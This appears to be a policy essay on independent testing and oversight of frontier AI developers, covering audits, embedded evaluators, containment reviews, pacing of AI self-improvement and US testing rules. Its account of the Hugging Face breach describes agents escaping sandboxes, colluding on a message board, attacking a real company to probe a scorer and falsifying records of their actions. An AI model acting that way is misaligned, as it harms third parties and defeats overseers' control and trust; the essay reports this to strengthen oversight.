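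The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for now because it lets an auditor compare what a company has written with what its staff do. For example, an auditor with API access to a finished model could not have discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that later broke into Hugging Face. An AAL-2 auditor who read the monitoring records and interviewed the staff might have discovered this, if monitoring was among the areas they sampled.

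Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The American centre's entire budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits. A leading developer could easily afford the audits, but finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying for them.

Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more of it. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge what each level in their proposal misses. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

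### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every use.

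On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work, but were still settling the details.

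Publication was harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

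By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to be much more open with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which the company announced that day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

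Anthropic offers other evaluators less, in three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. The third tier, which includes METR, combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. Starting new evaluators in the lowest tier is reasonable for security, and it also lets Anthropic watch how an evaluator behaves before deciding whether to let it publish freely.

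### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
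| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, a narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

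UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls this right to describe the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

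Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read Slack, the messaging system that staff use. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

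thezvi makes a more important criticism, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is one of the things an AAL-2 audit is supposed to establish. Apollo and METR get some of the deep access that AAL-2 requires, but only to answer particular technical questions. The projects may well find problems that OpenAI missed, and they go well beyond a few days with an API. They still fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access", and Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to it.

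Both programmes are small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right if an audit has to cover the whole company. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, but their silence about the rest should not be treated as approval.

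### The pressure to stay on good terms

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that an AI company, unlike a bank, chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them back.

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may gain public attention, but it risks losing access to the company's later models, so it has reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short test windows and limited API access also result from evaluators' dependence on the companies for access.

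METR has described how needing the four companies' goodwill affected its pilot with them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But readers can't tell how many of those claims METR would have investigated further if it hadn't needed that goodwill.

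METR also let every company withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. Suppose nine companies join such an exercise, three get alarming results, and two of those three withdraw. Readers would see one alarming result among seven companies instead of three among nine. There is no evidence that this happened in the pilot, but there would be none if a company had withdrawn silently.

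But at least one company has tolerated serious public criticism from an evaluator. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised the sample size and framing of an internal survey that Anthropic had cited. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than any of its other outside evaluators. METR is unusually well known, though, and a new evaluation firm with one large client would take a bigger risk by publishing such criticism.

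### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. An evaluator might leak trade secrets or take them to a rival, and a thief could use an evaluator's account to reach a company's systems. Anthropic also argues that some safety information would help malicious people if it became public. But a trade secret may be what an evaluator needs to know. For instance, a new architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be commercially valuable, but it would also make the model harder to monitor.

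Some of these risks are manageable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes several safeguards: staff log in with physical security keys or similar methods, most services accept only approved devices, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR also keeps its team embedded at Anthropic separate, so METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see that team's work. These are METR's own commitments, and a developer would presumably want to test them before relying on them.

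Brundage and colleagues also borrow methods from company takeovers, where a buyer must inspect a competitor's confidential records before the deal is final. Selected staff read the records in a closed environment and stay out of business decisions the information could influence. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, using monitored computers. The same environment should stop the developer from watching the tests, since a company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both sides this way, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

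Other precautions would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. An observer may discourage employees from speaking frankly. If the ban applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for access and feel more pressure to please it. Separate teams within one organisation, as at METR, would give most of the protection without this dependence.

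### Making evaluators less dependent

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended in November 2026 that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. An assigned auditor would not lose future work by displeasing the developer, and the threat of losing its licence would give it a reason to be strict. But the state would then hold the power to choose, and a public body can also lose its leadership and stop publishing, as the American centre recently did.

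The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for government checks. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with AI and cybersecurity experience. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources.

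Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but set rules for them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. That rule would considerably reduce a company's incentive to hide bad results.

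One commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested a simple rule for guaranteeing access: whenever at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The rule would be easy to check and would give evaluators access while the company is using the model internally. It would not cover records or conversations with staff. It would also put some burden on the company, and the commenter recalled how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems.

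Evaluators have also asked for a protected right to publish. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September 2026 calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's proposal of 14 October added private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Much of this would do a developer little harm, since an evaluator can disclose that it did not see certain records without revealing what was in them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted part of it, which makes the limits of their programmes easier for outsiders to see. However, a right to publish does not help evaluators that developers have not given access.

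Even a well-protected evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on decisions about development. A company can let METR work inside its offices and publish everything, then release the model anyway, unless it has promised to withhold the model after certain findings or the law requires it to.

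## Checks during training and before internal use

Most testing takes place in the weeks before release, when a model has been through months of training and staff may already be using it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported. A model that is able and inclined to break into other computers can do so during a test. Some models are never released to customers, so release checks don't cover them. One such model did most of the damage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

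### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag benchmark in which each task names the software weakness to exploit. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

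The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless set up or joined a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

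Nobody had directed the agents to attack a real company. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents could already produce the right flags by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

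Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board, and some of those refused to take part in the attack. The attack went ahead anyway because the others pooled what they discovered. A test that estimates how often a single agent misbehaves would miss this danger because it treats each agent as a separate trial.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed the activity later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the holes it knew about and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not realise the agents had been communicating. OpenAI did not link its agents to the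 attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning were already running on many of OpenAI's training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. The outside investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

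Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, so carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Axios reports that both companies disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

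### Containment review before dangerous tests

A containment review takes place before a test for dangerous abilities. Reviewers need to know which systems the agents can reach, how hard anyone has tried to break out of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which an agent runs), which monitors are on, and who can stop the run. They then decide whether the test may start, and with which model and protections.

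After the breach, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Using these in every test would make testing safer, but it might hide the abilities that testers are looking for. Monitoring is easier to justify because a monitor that only reads the record and alerts staff does not weaken the model, although it uses computing power.

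The reviewers should also look at the tasks. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or look for another way to score, and OpenAI's models rarely gave up. Removing every impossible task isn't practical, because it can be hard to tell whether a software weakness is exploitable. OpenAI is therefore rewarding its models during training for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

Reviewers of a containment plan can check only for the escape routes they can think of. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder. Reviewers should therefore assume that the sandbox may fail, and check how soon someone would notice and stop the run. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless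 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing was not the default in June. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued guidance on incidents of this kind. According to ExecutiveGov, it sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling cases where agents undermine their operators' controls, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. One is to confirm containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's restart in July shows why this matters, since agents had a new message board running by 8 July, the day the affected service was rebuilt, according to OpenAI's timeline. The guidance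 also recommends notifying the government but does not require it.

### Tests at intervals during training

Testers measure a partly trained model at set intervals to catch dangerous abilities soon after they appear, and the developer then decides whether to continue training, tighten security or stop. The faster abilities can emerge, the closer together the tests should be. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's rule allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

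*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for testing at every doubling of compute rather than every fourfold increase. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling guarantees at least two tests within that range, while testing at every fourfold increase guarantees only one. If an ability emerged over a threefold increase, the doubling rule would still guarantee a test along the way, but under the fourfold rule the ability could emerge fully between two tests.

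Compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, though. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways around its limits and exchanged data without permission. Axios reports that some received rewards after using such methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI identified these trends in its review after the breach. If someone had tracked them during the run, OpenAI could have changed the rewards or stopped training before the model took a cyber test. Interval tests should therefore include alignment evaluations.

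Outsiders could help with these checks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, in his September essay, wanted embedded evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour behind an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer won't wait that long at every interval, so routine checks will have to rely on automated monitors, which can miss behaviour their makers did not anticipate.

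### A safety case before a large training run

Anyone making a safety case for training has to argue, before the model exists, that the run will be safe. Buhl and colleagues include training in their definition of development, along with a model's design and fine-tuning. A case made this early would also partly satisfy Feakins and colleagues.

OpenAI's rules for such cases were still unfinished in September 2026, but its behaviour in August suggests what evidence they would need. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained models on a smaller scale, studied their behaviour and tested its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has begun assessing whether major advances in its algorithms are safe, and whether it can still monitor the resulting models, before it uses those advances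 in training. The case should also cover how the weights are protected from theft and when staff must stop the run. The developer uses this evidence to decide whether to start the run, reduce it or wait.

The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from small models to a large one. A small model may behave well only because it cannot do anything worse, and an important ability may appear partway through the large run. A safety case for training should therefore work as a temporary permit. For example, it could set a maximum rate of attempts by the model to get around restrictions, and lapse if the model exceeded that rate. The developer would then have to stop the run and make a new case using evidence from it.

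### Risk assessment before internal deployment

When a company's own staff start using a model, the model may get access to valuable code, confidential research and the computers that train its successors. A risk assessment at this point draws on tests of the trained model, a list of the systems it will be able to reach, and evidence that monitoring covers those systems. The company can then withhold the model, give it to a few teams or open it to all staff. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

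Written commitments cover training and internal use less fully than public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessment to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI's November rule goes further by requiring a safety review before any model enters internal use. Amodei's proposed legislation would let a regulator block internal deployment if the risk was unacceptable.

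A company that wants to use a model quickly can write the assessment to suit itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that any developer could game a required risk report, and that such reports work only when the company respects their purpose. Independent auditors would make gaming the reports harder if they had enough access to catch omissions.

An assessment before internal deployment also depends on where a company draws the line between research and use. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so such an assessment would not have stopped it. Developers need a containment review as well, including for research models that nobody plans to use or sell.

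### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Using a new model internally to develop its successor deserves a separate check. If the model starts this work immediately, the successor arrives sooner, and testers have less time to find out whether the model can be trusted with the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing, monitoring and shaping models would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

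METR's latest evidence, from 11 weeks spent examining Anthropic's internal data, suggests that AI already speeds up AI development considerably. METR's best estimate, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The evidence included three internal models that were better than any public one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Evaluators who see only released models could therefore miss the acceleration.

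Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now appear to have reached it. METR's central estimates are very close to the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, with an uncertainty range that extends well above and below 2.

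On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should set a speed limit on this process. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

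Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, and it exempts safety work. According to Global News, Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Global News sees the gap between 14 days and his own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days by itself could therefore lose much of its lead, which is a good reason to want a law that binds every company.

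A wait of *w* days limits self-improvement in two ways. If every model must wait before helping to build the next, there can be at most 365/*w* rounds of improvement a year, however fast the models work. The immediate effect is smaller, because staff can keep using the old model during the wait. If the new model would make the work *s* times as fast, the wait delays the work by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The table assumes, for illustration, that *s* is 1.5.

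| Wait | Most rounds per year | Setback from one wait | An assessment that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 5 days | Closer tests of a model near a danger level |
| 60 days | 6 | 20 days | An eight-week trial with novices |
| 90 days | 4 | 30 days | METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic |

The 14-day wait has little effect while each generation of models takes many months to build, and matters most if self-improvement becomes very fast. That is a sensible way to limit the speed of self-improvement. But it would still allow up to 26 rounds a year, far too many for anyone to examine each new model carefully, and it leaves no time for the slower tests that have produced some of the best evidence.

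When a waiting period ends, the model can start work even if testers have found something worrying, unless another rule prevents it. A company could also avoid the wait by calling each new version a minor update. The exemption for safety work makes sense because delaying that work would defeat the purpose of the wait, but safety and capability research overlap. For instance, a model that finds errors in training software makes the next model safer and probably more capable. Outsiders would need access to internal records to tell which kind of work the model was doing.

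In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They still think the US government should prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. This approach is reasonable given how uncertain METR's estimate is. It also suggests building the means to enforce a wait before deciding how long the wait should be.

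### The pauses so far

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 both followed incidents. In August it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and moved staff to security and safety work. In September it went further and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

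Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so it is closer to a planned check. The company moved pretraining of its next frontier model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That count is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were, but it is better to find them before training than to let a new model do so.

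Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A safety case with published conditions for restarting would let outsiders judge whether either company had done enough to justify restarting.

### Unfinished models and trade secrets

Developers can object that early checks test an unfinished model, whose abilities are still changing and which may not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests. The objection is sound for safeguard tests, because the protections customers will get do not exist yet, but weak for containment, because the unfinished model is the one running on the company's computers. OpenAI's August warning about Astra came from tests on an unfinished model, and later tests confirmed it. One case isn't enough to tell how often early warnings are right, but an unclear result can at least justify closer monitoring while testing continues.

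Trade secrets are a harder problem, because someone who checks a training run may learn how the company trains its models, while someone who tests a finished model only needs to see its answers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

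The second restriction did less harm. Wijk and colleagues could paraphrase other excerpts, and they said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In the Anthropic report, readers have to trust METR on one of the main points in dispute. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing facts that reveal little about their methods, such as the share of training and testing their monitors covered, the number of severe alerts, and how long staff took to stop each run.

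## Testing rules now in force

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish such facts, but several governments now have rules on testing, which fall into three kinds. Under voluntary testing, a government examines a model only if the developer agrees. Under a disclosure law, the developer chooses its own tests but must report what it did and found. Under compulsory evaluation or audit, the developer must test to a legal standard or let an outsider check its work. As of early December 2026, the US federal government relies on voluntary testing, California on disclosure and the European Union on compulsory evaluation. New York's disclosure law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

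### Early access for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The NSA director then decides whether a model has reached the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

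Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the 30 days can end well before the public release. If the partners then had the model for a month, the government would see it about two months before the public.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it expressly rules out reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the testers find. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence through the order, because it invokes no statute that would allow one.

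Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. The order adds to this existing testing a role for the NSA, a formal threshold and a government say in which trusted partners get a model first. That say has few limits, because the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, fears that an administration could use this power against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

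### How 90 days became 30

An early draft of the order would reportedly have made the review mandatory. By May 2026 the review had become voluntary, with a 90-day window that some in the industry wanted to cut to 14 days. Trump was due to sign this version on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that Politico published the draft the next day. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed the 30-day version in private.

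Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said the document was practically the same except for the shorter window, which he called a minor win for the industry.

Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests, but slower work such as the eight-week novice trial would have needed the longer window. The order covers only cyber ability, so shortening the window does less harm now than it would if the government extended the scheme to biology or AI research.

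### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House briefed companies on it three days later and had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even the leading developers had not seen the details beforehand.

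Outsiders know about the framework only from people who were briefed on it. Those people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026) that neither phrase is clearly defined. Companies were reportedly told they should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing at that stage lets the government check the protections customers will get, but it leaves developers little time to fix any problems found. It is also too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

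Open models are outside the scheme. The framework explicitly does not restrict them after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the scheme was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is fair, since their makers have no reason to volunteer. But the exclusion also applies to American open models, and a check before release matters most for these because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

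In September, sources told Axios that it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government or who would review its model. That month 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

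The benchmark has to stay secret for the test to be fair, but the White House could announce who tests a model, for how long, and what happens afterwards without making the test easier to pass.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The Accord is one page long and covers a wider range of dangers than the executive order.

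Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. First, an AI company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor also assesses it. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

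The company still chooses its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. If an auditor finds a fault, the company is supposed to fix it, but it does not have to delay a release in the meantime.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, listed in Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by that date too. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. That is workable if they help to write the standards, but publishing the standards would let outsiders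 see whether the companies had made them too lenient.

### California's disclosure law

California law now requires some of what the federal schemes request. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

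California's SB-53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have additional duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

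A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside evaluators. It must also summarise the risk assessment in its report on a new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would comply by saying so. The law does not prescribe any particular test or pass mark.

What happens after a bad result therefore depends on the developer's own framework, but SB 53 makes that framework enforceable. If a large developer breaks its published policy, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still rewrite its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of penalties gives companies an incentive to write vague policies, because a clause such as "may be reviewed" is almost impossible to break. For any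 of these large developers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 addresses internal use, which most release checks miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public does not get these summaries, but the state can learn from them about a dangerous model that the developer never intends to sell.

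The rules on reporting incidents are narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would depend on whether it fits the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the company under the law.

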